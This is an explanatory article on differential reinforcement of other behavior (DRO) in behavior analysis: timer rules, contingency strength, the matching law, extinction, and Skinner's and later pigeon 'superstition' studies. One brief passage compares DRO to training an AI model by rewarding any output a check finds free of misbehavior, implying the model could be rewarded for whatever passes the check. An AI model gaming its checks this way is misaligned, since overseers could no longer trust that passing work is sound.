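# Differential reinforcement of other behavior and the risk of rewarding whatever else occurs

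## What the procedure is and how it is carried out

Differential reinforcement of other behavior, or DRO, is a method for reducing an unwanted behavior by rewarding its absence. Therapists and teachers use it mostly with children and with people who have autism or learning disabilities, and psychologists run versions of it in the laboratory with rats, pigeons and students at computers. The person running the procedure picks one behavior to reduce, starts a timer, and gives a reward if the behavior has not occurred by the time the timer runs out.

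Suppose a boy hits his own head, and a therapist gives him a token for every 30 seconds in which he does not. He can trade the tokens later for something he likes. After 25 seconds without a hit, the boy begins to scream, and he is still screaming when the timer sounds. The therapist must still give him a token, because earning it depends only on whether he hit his head. The rule does not determine whether the token will make him scream more often.

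### The basic terms

Behavior analysts study how the consequences of a behavior change how often it later occurs. They call an event a *reinforcer*, or in everyday language a "reward", if it makes the behavior it follows more likely. A sticker that changes nothing is therefore not a reinforcer, even if the teacher meant it as one. O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) checked for this effect in *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*. They first gave adults a screen with two buttons, one that earned a point per click and one that earned nothing. They would use a person's data only if that person was clicking the button that earned points more often by the last of three minutes.

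The *target response* is the unwanted behavior, here the head-hitting. *Other behavior* is anything else the boy does, including playing with a truck, staring at the wall and screaming.

*Extinction* means withholding the reinforcer that used to follow a response. Head-hitting is often reinforced by its consequences. Miller (1995) describes two common ones in *An experimental analysis of the momentary DRO schedule*. A person may have learned that hurting themselves reliably brings staff over or gets them out of something unpleasant. If the boy's hitting has been bringing him attention, extinction means that the adults stop giving him attention when he hits. O'Neill and colleagues point out that DRO plans often include this step. Two things then change for the boy at once, because hitting no longer brings attention and going without hitting is now reinforced. If the hitting declines, either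 change could be the reason, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

Two related procedures help show what is distinctive about DRO. In *noncontingent reinforcement* (NCR), the therapist delivers reinforcers on a time-based schedule, whatever the boy is doing. In *differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* (DRA), the therapist reinforces one chosen response, such as tapping an adult's arm to ask for attention. Most definitions of DRA also require putting the problem behavior on extinction, though Vollmer, Peters and colleagues argue in *On the definition of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* that they should not.

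If the timer sounds while the boy is screaming, a therapist using NCR or DRO gives him the token. A therapist using DRA does not, because he has to tap an arm to earn it. If the boy had hit his head ten seconds earlier, the therapist using NCR would still have given him the token, but the one using DRO would have withheld it. DRO therefore distinguishes hitting from other behavior but treats all other behavior the same.

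### Where the name came from

The name dates from George Reynolds's work with pigeons in 1961. Reynolds was investigating why some behaviors increase as others decrease. By Miller's account, he first reinforced the birds for pecking, then for not pecking, and found that pecking fell to a low rate. Clinicians quickly saw that the procedure could reduce problem behavior, though that was not the purpose of Reynolds's work. By 1965 one group had applied it to hyperactivity in a child with learning disabilities, and a year later another had applied it to a child's scratching.

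Reynolds's label was one of several. ABA Technologies' *The Term DRO*, a short essay on the label's history, notes that R. T. Kelleher described an identical procedure in the same volume of the same journal and called it "differential reinforcement of pausing". The journal had received Kelleher's paper two months before Reynolds's. B. F. Skinner had written in 1938 of reinforcing "not responding", which later writers shortened to "not R".

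The name matters because each one implies a different idea of what the reinforcer acts on. "Differential reinforcement of other behavior" implies that some other response is getting stronger and crowding out the target response, whereas "pausing" and "not R" imply that the reinforcer strengthens the absence of the target response. The essay's preferred name is "differential reinforcement of zero (response) rate", which describes what the experimenter does (deliver a reinforcer when the count of target responses is zero) and keeps the same initials. Teachers' materials sometimes give this version alongside the standard one.

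"Omission training" is the most ambiguous of the rival names. It came from a similar procedure in classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which one event comes to signal another. Rieg, Smith and Vyse (1993), in *Differential reinforcement of other behavior and response suppression*, treat it as the clinical term for what laboratories call DRO. Other behavior analysts use it for a form of punishment, in which a person who misbehaves loses something they would otherwise have had. That usage points to another interpretation of DRO, in which perhaps no particular behavior gets stronger and the target response fades because each instance of it loses or delays a reward.

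ABA Technologies objects to the standard name because the "other behavior" is hypothetical. Nobody specifies it, so nobody measures it, yet people come to speak of it as the cause of the target response's disappearance. An observer of ordinary DRO can report only that the target response has gone. This objection to the name seems right, but other behavior may still change, and someone would have to count it to find out.

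### Rules for the timer

Most DRO is *whole-interval* DRO, in which the person must go without the target response for the entire interval. In the *resetting* form, the therapist starts a 30-second timer. If the boy hits, the therapist waits until he has stopped and then restarts the timer from zero. If the timer runs out, the therapist delivers the token and starts a new interval. In the *non-resetting* form, the timer keeps running after a hit. The boy gets no token at the end of that interval, and the next one begins on schedule.

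In *momentary* DRO, the therapist checks only at the instant the interval ends. She rewards the boy if he is not hitting at that instant, even if he hit earlier in the interval.

A timeline makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the interval is 30 seconds and, over two minutes, the boy gives his head one quick hit at 20 seconds and another at 70 seconds.

| Rule | When the tokens come | Tokens in two minutes |
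|---|---|---|
| Whole-interval DRO, resetting | 50 s, 100 s | 2 |
| Whole-interval DRO, non-resetting | 60 s, 120 s | 2 |
| Momentary DRO | 30 s, 60 s, 90 s, 120 s | 4 |
| NCR every 30 seconds | 30 s, 60 s, 90 s, 120 s | 4 |

The boy earns the same number of tokens here under both whole-interval rules, but the rules differ in what happens when he hits repeatedly. Under the resetting rule, every hit restarts the 30-second wait for the next token. Under the non-resetting rule, he loses the token due at 90 seconds because of the hit at 70, and further hits before 90 seconds have no additional penalty. This may be partly why most users of DRO reset the timer.

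On this timeline, the momentary rule delivers exactly the same reinforcers as NCR. The two differ only when the boy is in the middle of a hit at the moment of the check. That will be rare for a quick slap and common for something like body-rocking, which can fill most of an hour, so how strict a momentary check is depends a good deal on the behavior.

Despite its lenient rule, momentary DRO reduced the target behavior at least as well as whole-interval DRO in six of Miller's ten experiments. Wherever Miller compared the amount of reinforcement, the momentary schedule delivered more. There was less support for the expectation that momentary DRO would be easier to run. People who ran the whole-interval schedule rated it as no more difficult than others rated the momentary one, and they delivered reinforcers more accurately, although having a second task to do at the same time upset them more.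 Miller calls the result on ease of use provisional because no one in those experiments tried both schedules.

The interval can also be *fixed* or *variable*. A fixed interval stays at 30 seconds, while a variable one changes around an average, so the boy might face 15 seconds, then 45, then 25. Varying the interval makes sense with a momentary rule, since a person who can predict the check need only behave well when it comes. Lindberg and colleagues tried this combination in 1999 with three people whose self-injury was maintained by social rewards. According to the abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *DRO contingencies*, fixed-interval, variable-interval and variable-momentary DRO all reduced the self-injury. The researchers recommended the variable-momentary form as an alternative because nobody has to watch continuously.

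The main practical burden of the resetting whole-interval form is continuous watching. O'Neill and colleagues note that a parent or an aide must monitor constantly for the target response, reset the timer each time it occurs, and remember to deliver the reinforcer when it does not. Delivering the reinforcer is easy to forget because only the timer cues the adult when a child has gone half a minute without the target response, whereas a polite request would itself prompt the adult to respond.

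Laboratory researchers describe the procedure with two time intervals. The first is the time from one reinforcer to the next if the target response never occurs. The second is how long a target response postpones the next reinforcer. Both are 30 seconds in the therapist's resetting rule, but they can differ. Rieg and colleagues trained 40 rats to press a lever for food and then tried to eliminate the pressing. For three groups, food came every 10 seconds as long as the rat did not press, and a press imposed a delay of 2, 6 or 18 seconds, depending on the group. A fourth group got no food, which is extinction.

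With the 2-second delay, a rat could press freely for the first 8 seconds of each cycle without postponing the next pellet, whereas with the 18-second delay any press postponed it considerably. Pressing fell more with longer delays. After a second experiment that doubled all the times, the researchers concluded that the delay's length relative to the normal gap between reinforcers mattered more than its absolute length. In both experiments, the rats with the shortest delay kept pressing more than the rats on extinction. A DRO schedule with too short a delay can therefore reduce a behavior less than extinction does.

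### Setting the first interval and lengthening it

Before starting, the therapist takes a baseline by counting how often the target response occurs without intervention. If the boy hits his head 12 times in 10 minutes, he averages one hit every 50 seconds, so the first interval should be somewhat shorter, perhaps 40 seconds.

The reason is that a reinforcer cannot affect the boy's behavior until he has received it. If his hits fell at random moments with an average gap of *m* seconds, the chance of an interval of *t* seconds passing without one would be *e*^(−*t*/*m*). With an average gap of 50 seconds, the chance is about 45 percent for a 40-second interval, 37 percent for a 50-second interval and 14 percent for a 100-second interval. Real hitting tends to come in bursts, so these figures are a rough guide, but longer intervals are still less likely to pass without a hit. A therapist who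 starts at 100 seconds will have few chances to deliver the reinforcer, and the boy may never learn that he can earn it by not hitting.

Repp, Felce and Barton (1991), in *The Effects of Initial Interval Size on the Efficacy of DRO Schedules*, tested this with disruptive students who had moderate disabilities. They observed six students in two classrooms. In one room the first interval equaled the average gap between disruptions at baseline, and in the other it was twice as long. A second experiment compared the two interval lengths with three more students. In both experiments the shorter interval was much more effective. The study included only nine students and did not test intervals below the average, so the advice to start a little below the average rests on the reasoning above and on common practice.

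The rule of thumb needs adjusting when the target response is repeated very quickly. In O'Neill and colleagues' computer task, the target response was a mouse click, and an interval shorter than the average gap between clicks would have meant giving points absurdly often. They based the interval on the gap between rewards instead. Clicking had earned a point at most once every 4 seconds during baseline, so they set the DRO interval at 2 seconds.

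Handing out tokens every 40 seconds for the rest of a school year is impractical, so the interval has to grow. In what Miller calls *escalating* DRO, the therapist keeps the interval constant until the behavior has stayed below a preset level, then lengthens the interval slightly and repeats the process. The boy might go from 40 seconds to 50 and then to a minute, and after some weeks he might earn one token for a whole lesson.

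Intervals vary widely in practice. In *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, a study of repetitive behavior in children with autism, the researchers gave a bite of food and some praise after each 30 seconds without the behavior. A child mastered that phase only when 90 percent of intervals were free of the behavior in two consecutive sessions. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes an Italian prison where the interval was a day. Each evening, staff gave a blue smiley-face sticker to any participant who had not destroyed property, attacked anyone or injured himself, regardless of what else he had done that day.

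### Why clinicians use it, and the usual worry

When Miller surveyed the literature in the mid-1990s, DRO was the most widely used differential reinforcement method. One review had found twice as many studies of it as of the next most popular treatments. Much of its appeal is that the therapist can give the first reward without having to choose or teach a replacement behavior beforehand.

*Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* gives this reason for starting every dog on DRO. The dogs behaved badly when left alone, and the reward was the owner coming back into the room for a minute. A dog that can earn the reward by doing anything except the problem behavior is more likely to earn it than a dog that must perform one particular act. The reasons for using DRO in the Italian prison were that the warden approved it, it was fairly easy to run,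 and it had worked with other groups.

DRA takes more work at the outset. The guidance page *Differential Reinforcement* recommends it for children because it reduces the problem while building a useful skill, but warns that the new skill is unlikely to appear unless adults teach and prompt it as well as reinforce it. The extra work can be worthwhile. *A Comparison of Differential Reinforcement Procedures for Treating Automatically Reinforced Behavior* (2019) tested both methods with three people with autism and found that DRA was better at reducing repetitive behavior and getting tasks done.

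In practice the two often overlap. In the checklist from the National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders' *Differential Reinforcement of Other Behaviors* (2010), staff explicitly teach a replacement skill and reinforce it, which is DRA by the definitions given here. A school that reports using "DRO" may have done much more than reinforce the absence of the problem behavior, and any benefit may have come from the teaching.

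LEARN Behavioral, a therapy provider, describes two common worries about DRO in its glossary. The procedure does not teach the learner what to do instead, and it may inadvertently reinforce another problem behavior. The first point follows directly from the rule, but the idea that the boy's token will strengthen his screaming is a prediction that could be wrong. Behavior analysts call the supposed process *adventitious reinforcement*, meaning that a reinforcer strengthens a response it merely happened to follow. Hangen, Romero and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction experimentally in *"Other" behavior and the DRO*, repeating earlier work that had found some evidence for it.

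Practitioners plan for this possibility. Under the same national checklist, staff look for new interfering behaviors when they review a plan. A therapist who notices the screaming can add it to the list of target responses, much as the Italian program listed three kinds of misconduct instead of one. The boy then loses his token for screaming too, but he could still earn it while spitting or biting his hand until someone added those behaviors as well.

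Some developers train an AI model by rewarding it whenever a human or automatic check finds no misbehavior in its output. Like the therapist's rule, this one specifies only what must be absent, so any output that passes the check can earn the reward.

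## What a reward for absence could strengthen

DRO usually reduces the target response, but behavior analysts disagree about why. The tokens may strengthen whatever else the boy is doing when they arrive, so that playing or screaming takes up time he would otherwise spend hitting. Or hitting may fade because it no longer brings attention, and he may try other things because people and animals generally do so when a familiar response stops working. He may also learn that hitting loses him tokens, in which case the tokens need not strengthen any particular activity.

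If the tokens strengthen the screaming, the therapist is helping to create a new problem. If extinction causes it, the screaming should appear even without tokens and then die down. If the boy has only learned that hitting means missing a token, he may scream more because he has more free time, but he should do more of everything else too. More than one of these processes could occur in the same child.

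### Accidental reinforcement of other behavior

The idea that a reward can strengthen a response by coincidence comes from B. F. Skinner, who saw pigeons develop odd rituals when food arrived every 15 seconds regardless of what they did. In his explanation, quoted by Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), a bird that happens to be doing something when food appears, such as turning in a circle, tends to do it again. If the next food comes before that tendency wears off, the bird will probably be turning then too, which strengthens the turning further.

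DRO should suit this process better than Skinner's arrangement did. Skinner's food could arrive during any behavior, whereas every DRO token arrives during something other than hitting. If the boy is screaming when the first few tokens arrive, he may scream more, which makes him more likely to be screaming when the next one comes. The more of a session he spends on other behavior, the less time he has left for hitting.

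The process depends on short intervals between rewards. A token given every 30 seconds could follow the same activity many times in an hour. In the Italian prison program, stickers came a day apart, so Skinner's argument gives little reason to expect any particular behavior to increase.

In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) review the evidence on noncontingent reinforcement (NCR), which delivers rewards by the clock. They note that problem behavior often drops as soon as NCR begins, which is too early for a series of coincidences to have built up a competing habit. An equally sudden drop under DRO would be just as hard to explain by a competing habit.

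### Contiguity and contingency

Skinner's argument relies on *contiguity*, which means that the reinforcer came just after the response. Contiguity can occur without *contingency*, in which the reinforcer comes more often after that response than it does otherwise.

Vollmer, Borrero and colleagues (2001), in *Identifying Possible Contingencies During Descriptive Analyses of Severe Behavior Disorders*, give an example. Suppose a parent pays attention to a child after one in five of the child's self-injuries. If the parent ignores the child the rest of the time, this is occasional reinforcement. If the parent is just as likely to pay attention when the child has not self-injured, self-injury does not make attention more likely. If the parent pays attention half the time when the child has not self-injured, self-injury makes attention less likely. Attention follows one in five self-injuries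 in all three cases, so contiguity is the same and only contingency differs.

*Contingency strength* puts a number on the difference:

contingency strength = P(reinforcer, given the response) − P(reinforcer, given no response)

In the parent's case, the difference is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 if attention comes only after self-injury, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 if attention is equally likely at other times, and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 if it is more likely at other times. The difference can range from −1, when the reinforcer always follows the absence of the response and never the response itself, to 1, when it always follows the response and never its absence. Vollmer and colleagues use DRO as their example of a negative contingency because the reinforcer can follow the absence of the target response but never the response itself.

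Contiguity alone does not seem enough to keep a behavior going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite experiments in which a response declined even though reinforcers sometimes followed it closely, because reinforcers were equally likely at other times. This is a serious problem for the idea that NCR accidentally strengthens behavior, since delivering reinforcers by time alone should give every response a contingency strength of about zero. In one computer experiment Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, the measured contingency strength for a second response option was −0.55.

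Under DRO, by contrast, the boy can be more likely to earn a token while he is doing some other activity, such as screaming, than while he is not, because hitting earns nothing. A simple model shows how large that advantage can be.

### A model of the momentary check

The following model is the writer's own illustration. A therapist using momentary DRO looks at a boy when a timer sounds and gives him a token unless he is hitting at that instant. The boy spends a share *t* of his time hitting, a share *s* screaming, and the remaining 1 − *s* − *t* doing everything else.

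If he is screaming at the check, he always gets a token. If he is not screaming, he is either hitting, which earns nothing, or doing something else, which earns a token. His chance of a token when he is not screaming is therefore (1 − *s* − *t*)/(1 − *s*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the contingency strength of screaming:

1 − (1 − *s* − *t*)/(1 − *s*) = *t*/(1 − *s*)

Suppose he hits 40 percent of the time and screams 20 percent of the time. The contingency strength of screaming is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because he is certain of a token when he is screaming and has an even chance of one when he is not. If treatment reduces hitting to 5 percent while screaming stays at 20 percent, the contingency strength falls to 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. He then gets a token at nearly every check whether or not he screams, so screaming gives him almost no advantage.

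The rule therefore favors screaming while hitting is common. This advantage fades as hitting disappears and would return if hitting did. "Accidental" is a slightly misleading word for what happens early in treatment, because screaming really does improve the boy's chances of earning the reward, even though nobody intended to reward it.

The same formula applies to playing with a truck. With hitting at 40 percent, an activity that takes up 5 percent of his time has a contingency strength of 0.42, only a little below the 0.5 for screaming. The rule boosts every activity except hitting, and boosts common ones slightly more. This is no strong reason to expect screaming to increase more than play. If it does, screaming may have coincided with the reward more often by chance, or it may be getting him something else, such as attention.

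The model makes three assumptions:

- **He does one thing at a time.** If he sometimes screams while hitting, those screams earn nothing and screaming has less of an advantage.
- **The therapist sees every hit.** If she missed half of the hits at her checks, half of them would earn tokens, and the contingency strength of screaming would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.
- **A token affects only what he is doing when it arrives.** If it also strengthens what he did a few seconds earlier, it could strengthen a hit that ended just before the check.

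The numbers also change under a whole-interval rule, because he can lose the token for hitting himself earlier in the interval even if he is screaming at the end. Screaming could then have a negative contingency strength. For instance, if he usually screams right after hitting himself, most of his screams come when he has just lost a token or restarted the timer.

### Sharing out behavior according to reward

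Other behavior can also displace hitting without any coincidence. According to the *matching law*, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein developed, people and animals divide their behavior among activities in proportion to the reinforcement each one brings. McDowell (1982), in *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect*, explains the version for a single response:

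*R* = *k* × *r*/(*r* + *r*ₑ)

Here *R* is how often the response occurs, *r* is the rate at which it earns reinforcers, and *r*ₑ is the rate of reinforcement from every other source, including rewards that don't depend on any response. The constant *k* is the highest rate the response could reach. How often someone makes the response therefore depends on what other reinforcement is available as well as on what the response earns.

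McDowell fitted this equation to an 11-year-old boy who scratched himself and whose family reinforced the scratching by telling him off. The fit gave a maximum of about 256 scratches an hour and reinforcement from other sources equivalent to about 50 reprimands an hour. With 50 actual reprimands an hour, the equation predicts 128 scratches an hour. If the family also provided 50 equally valuable rewards an hour for other things, the predicted rate falls to 85, even though scratching would bring as many reprimands as before.

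The curve fit the boy's scratching almost perfectly, but it had two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only four observation periods. Experiments in which people pressed buttons for money provide better support. The equation accounted for an average of 96 percent of the variation across 20 data sets. When people had two buttons, they pressed the first less as the second paid more, even though the first still paid at the same rate.

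DRO can affect both parts of the equation. The tokens add to the reinforcement for other behavior, and extinction removes the attention that hitting used to bring. NCR also adds reinforcement from another source, so it should reduce hitting even if hitting still brings attention. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study with a similar result in three boys whose problem behavior got them a 20-second break from instructions. When a therapist began giving them a favorite food and brief praise every 15 seconds, their problem behavior fell even though it still earned breaks.

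In the model above, a boy who hits 40 percent of the time and screams 20 percent is screaming at one-third of the checks that earn a token. If he strictly followed the matching law, dividing his time in proportion to the tokens each behavior earned, he would stop hitting, and his screaming would rise from 20 to 33 percent and stay there. Screaming would reach the same level if the tokens strengthened nothing and he divided the time he had spent hitting in proportion to what he was already doing. A rise in screaming is therefore weak evidence that the tokens strengthened it.

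Delivering a reinforcer can also change behavior by prompting other activities. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that food prompts people and animals to approach it, eat it and look for more, while attention may prompt a child to look at the therapist and talk. These activities leave less time for problem behavior, and they can begin with the first delivery. This may help explain the sudden drops in problem behavior under NCR, and the same could happen under DRO.

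### Extinction and the variety it produces

Extinction could explain both the decline in hitting and an increase in other behavior. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) call the increase in variation during extinction the best-established generalization about how behavior varies. A person whose key no longer opens the door may jiggle it, push the door and knock, even though none of these actions has been rewarded that day.

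In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave six rats five levers to press, but only the middle one produced condensed milk. The researchers measured how widely each rat spread its presses, on a scale from 0 bits (all presses on one lever) to 2.3 bits (equal use of all five). The rats scored between 0.1 and 1.3 while the middle lever still worked, and between 1.1 and 2 after the milk stopped.

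Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. The rats pressed the middle lever far less during extinction, so a wider spread does not necessarily mean that they pressed the other levers more often. The researchers also stopped the milk in a different chamber, with its own lights and smell. When the rats returned to the original chamber, the spread narrowed again even though there was still no milk, so the change of chamber may have partly caused the wider spread.

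An older experiment, which Benavides and colleagues describe, avoids the second problem. Antonitis trained rats to poke their noses anywhere along a 50-centimeter slot. Their pokes became more concentrated each time food was available and spread out each time the experimenter withdrew it.

Other behavior can also increase for a less random reason. In *The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes*, Heinicke (2011) discusses behaviors that a person uses to get the same thing. If hitting and screaming have both brought the boy attention, and adults stop responding only to the hitting, he has a good reason to scream. Heinicke describes an adolescent who had several ways of escaping demands, some milder than others. When only the milder ones stopped working, he used the more severe ones more. The tokens would not be needed to explain an increase in the boy's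 screaming, which could last as long as screaming brought attention.

The strongest evidence that extinction increases other behavior would be an equally large increase without tokens. Hangen and colleagues found something close to this when they counted two kinds of other response in children. One kind was more frequent under extinction than under DRO. The researchers suggest that extinction may also cause the increases under DRO.

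However, extinction cannot fully explain every reduction. The three boys who received food and praise improved even though their problem behavior still earned them breaks. Their treatment was NCR rather than DRO, but it shows that adding rewards can reduce a behavior that is still being reinforced.

### Learning that the target response costs a reward

In the model above, hitting has a contingency strength of −1, because the boy never gets a token if he is hitting at the check and always gets one if he is not. That is a much clearer signal than the small and shrinking advantage of screaming. He could learn from it to stop hitting without coming to prefer any other activity.

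Mice can learn to stop making a response that delays a reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had learned to press a lever for a reward began receiving it automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the timer. Mice with limited training soon pressed much less. Mice with extensive training kept pressing at high rates for the whole hour, so they received far fewer rewards. Pressing delayed the reward for both groups, so such a delay does not guarantee that an animal will change a well-practiced habit. A child who has hit himself for years might respond more like the extensively trained mice.

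Comparisons with free rewards support the same conclusion. Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO)* summarizes a 1971 experiment in which DRO reduced rats' lever pressing faster than a matched supply of food delivered regardless of pressing. This result is consistent with the rats learning that pressing delayed food. But free food can arrive just after a press, which might have kept the comparison rats pressing for longer.

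The same ambiguity affects the finding by Rieg and colleagues that rats pressed less when each press postponed food for longer. A longer delay is a greater penalty for pressing, but it also leaves a longer gap between a press and the next food, so the food is less likely to reinforce the press.

A child who learns this way may need occasional reminders. Once the boy stops hitting, he gets tokens on schedule, just as he would under NCR, and he can find out whether hitting would still lose him a token only by hitting again. If he relies on what he has learned about losing tokens, he should still hit a few times during successful treatment, and each lost token should discourage further hitting.

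In *Adventitious reinforcement during long-duration DRO exposure*, Rey, Betz and colleagues (2020) conclude that DRO's effect probably depends on how easily a person can tell that the rule is in force.

### How the predictions differ

Whenever hitting falls, the boy must do something else with the time. If hitting falls from 40 to 5 percent of his time and he splits the freed time among his other activities in their existing proportions, screaming rises from 20 percent to about 32 percent even if nothing has strengthened it. The table shows whether each explanation predicts an increase in other behavior beyond what fills the freed time.

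| Procedure | Accidental reinforcement | Extinction | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO, early | Increase | Increase | None |
| DRO, late | Lasts if contiguity is enough; fades if contingency is needed | Fades | None |
| NCR, early | Possible increase, by coincidence | Smaller increase than under extinction | None |
| NCR, late | Lasts only if contiguity is enough | Little or none | None |
| Extinction, early | None | Increase at least as large as under DRO | None |
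| Extinction, late | None | Fades | None |

The extinction column refers to the general rise in variety and leaves out the case in which screaming still brings attention, because that increase could last. The smaller effect under NCR is plausible because the person keeps receiving reinforcers. Heinicke cites a study of three women who injured themselves, in which NCR produced fewer of the side effects associated with extinction than DRO did.

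Comparing DRO with extinction can help show whether the tokens strengthen other behavior. If other behavior increases more under DRO, the tokens are probably contributing. An equal or larger increase under extinction suggests that they are unnecessary. Seeing an increase fade doesn't settle the question, because both extinction and a weakening contingency predict it.

The results so far are mixed. Unlike Hangen and colleagues, Rey and colleagues found that other responding increased more under DRO than under extinction or time-based rewards. The increase usually faded, but the target response stayed low. Accidental reinforcement could explain the early increase, but it doesn't explain well why the target response stayed low after the other response had declined.

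That conclusion applies only to the responses the researchers counted. Rey and colleagues gave people two options on a computer, and a participant who stopped using both could have been doing anything else. Clinical research has a similar gap, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez found no clinical studies of NCR that had measured more than a narrow, preselected range of other behavior. If a therapist records only hitting and playing, the tokens could strengthen screaming without the data showing it.

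## Animal experiments on accidental and omission-based reward

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described what eight hungry pigeons did when food came on a timer. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a hopper of grain swung into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds developed something like a ritual. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The other two birds developed no clear ritual. Skinner had seen these movements rarely, if at all, before the feedings began.

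Skinner proposed that the food had strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived, which would explain why the rituals varied. One bird's ritual had drifted from a turn of the head into a hopping step. When Skinner turned off the feeding clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when feeding resumed. But after he extinguished it a second time and restarted the clock, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never hopped again. We would expect such a switch if chance decides which response the food strengthens.

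The hopping is also the only response that Skinner recorded by machine, using a device under the bird that registered each step. He observed everything else by eye. He wrote that two observers could agree perfectly in counting the rituals, but he published no counts, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that the record of one bird's steps is the only quantitative data in the paper. Skinner never doubted the result. In a passage quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he says he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration. The repetitions are good evidence that pigeons develop odd routines when food comes at regular intervals, but much weaker evidence about what causes those routines.

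Skinner expected short intervals to work best, partly because pigeons behave alike just after eating. He wrote that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would look much the same, while photographs taken after ten seconds would show birds all over the cage. He therefore made the testable prediction that food delivered at very short intervals would strengthen holding the head toward the opening where the grain had just disappeared.

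### Recording everything the pigeons did

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded the birds' behavior in much more detail. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of activity, so the researchers could work out what each bird was doing in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received free food over 72 to 137 daily sessions, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds.

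The birds' behavior fell into two classes. *Interim activities*, such as turning, flapping the wings and pecking the floor, came soon after a feeding, when the next one was not yet due. The *terminal response* began later, six to eight seconds after the last feeding on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until the food arrived. Interim activities differed somewhat from bird to bird, but the terminal response was nearly always pecking at the wall that held the food hopper. A bird might skip one of its usual activities, but it never performed them out of order.

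Skinner's explanation does not easily account for interim activities, because food rarely arrived while a bird was doing them. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals Skinner described were interim activities, since these are often more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training.

The way the terminal response developed is a bigger problem. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than doing anything else. This is close to what Skinner had predicted for short intervals, and it was also the behavior that food followed most often. Accidental reinforcement should have maintained it, but in later sessions it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth sessions. It had not pecked the wall in any earlier session, so there had been no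 pecks for the food to strengthen.

Staddon and Simmelhag thought that most cases involved a process closer to Pavlovian conditioning. Pavlov's dogs salivated at signals that food was coming. For a pigeon fed at regular intervals, the passage of time is such a signal, and pecking is how pigeons eat.

### Why similar birds count against accident

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran nine experiments, typically with four pigeons and food every 15 seconds. In the first, all four birds developed almost the same pattern within two sessions. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. Then they returned to the wall around it, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it with their feet. Many of the behaviors Skinner listed were parts of this one routine, which nearly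 every bird shared.

This time nobody saw the birds peck the wall. When given 50 sessions, two of four pigeons eventually pecked it in about a fifth of observations, and one of four birds from a different breed also came to peck it persistently. The two research teams disagree about how common pecking is, but both found that birds under the same schedule came to behave alike.

Accidental reinforcement is unlikely to give every bird the same ritual. If each of four birds were equally likely to pick up any one of six rituals, all four would end up with the same one only once in 216 tries. But pigeons are not equally likely to pick up every ritual. If most of them tend to be near the hopper when food is due, the same few movements are more likely to be reinforced in all of them, and Skinner himself acknowledged that the clock in effect selected from a limited set of responses.

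Timberlake and Lucas replied that if accidental rewards shaped a tendency the birds already shared, the birds should start out alike and grow more different as each had different accidental rewards. They could not test this precisely, but their impression was that behavior varied more at first and then settled into the common pattern.

Their other experiments give firmer support. They trained two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, then gave all four free food. Both trained responses were frequent at the start, so food should often have followed them, but they declined rapidly and the usual routine at the wall replaced them. In another experiment, four birds went through 12 sessions without food and then received free food again. Their old routine returned, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had switched to a new response.

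A third experiment made food depend on the behavior it had previously followed only by chance. Birds that already had the routine were fed as soon as they had stayed near the hopper for three seconds. If chance pairings with food had been maintaining the behavior, a reliable reward should have increased it sharply. Instead, three of the four birds spent a slightly smaller share of their time at the wall, because they still walked away after each meal and the meals now came sooner. When the researchers held the rate of feeding constant, they found no consistent change.

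The surroundings had a larger effect. When the feeder was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, much as pigeons search for scattered grain. Species also mattered in a study that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe. When given free food, ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, but chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

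Accidental reinforcement does not seem to have created the behavior, but it could have contributed to differences between birds. Individual pigeons had recognizable styles, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. Birds that had learned to turn also kept moving around more than those that had learned to peck.

### When a trained response no longer matters

A boy who has hit himself for attention is more like a pigeon that has learned to peck for grain than like one of Skinner's untrained birds. Several researchers have trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food on a similar schedule whether or not the birds pecked. Because the birds were already pecking a good deal, the free food would often have arrived just after a peck. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking still declined in many of these experiments, often to near zero.

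Some birds did keep pecking, and the usual explanation was accidental reinforcement. Timberlake and Lucas suggest instead that the lit key and frequent food may be enough to prompt pecking, because a well-trained peck at the key is close to natural feeding.

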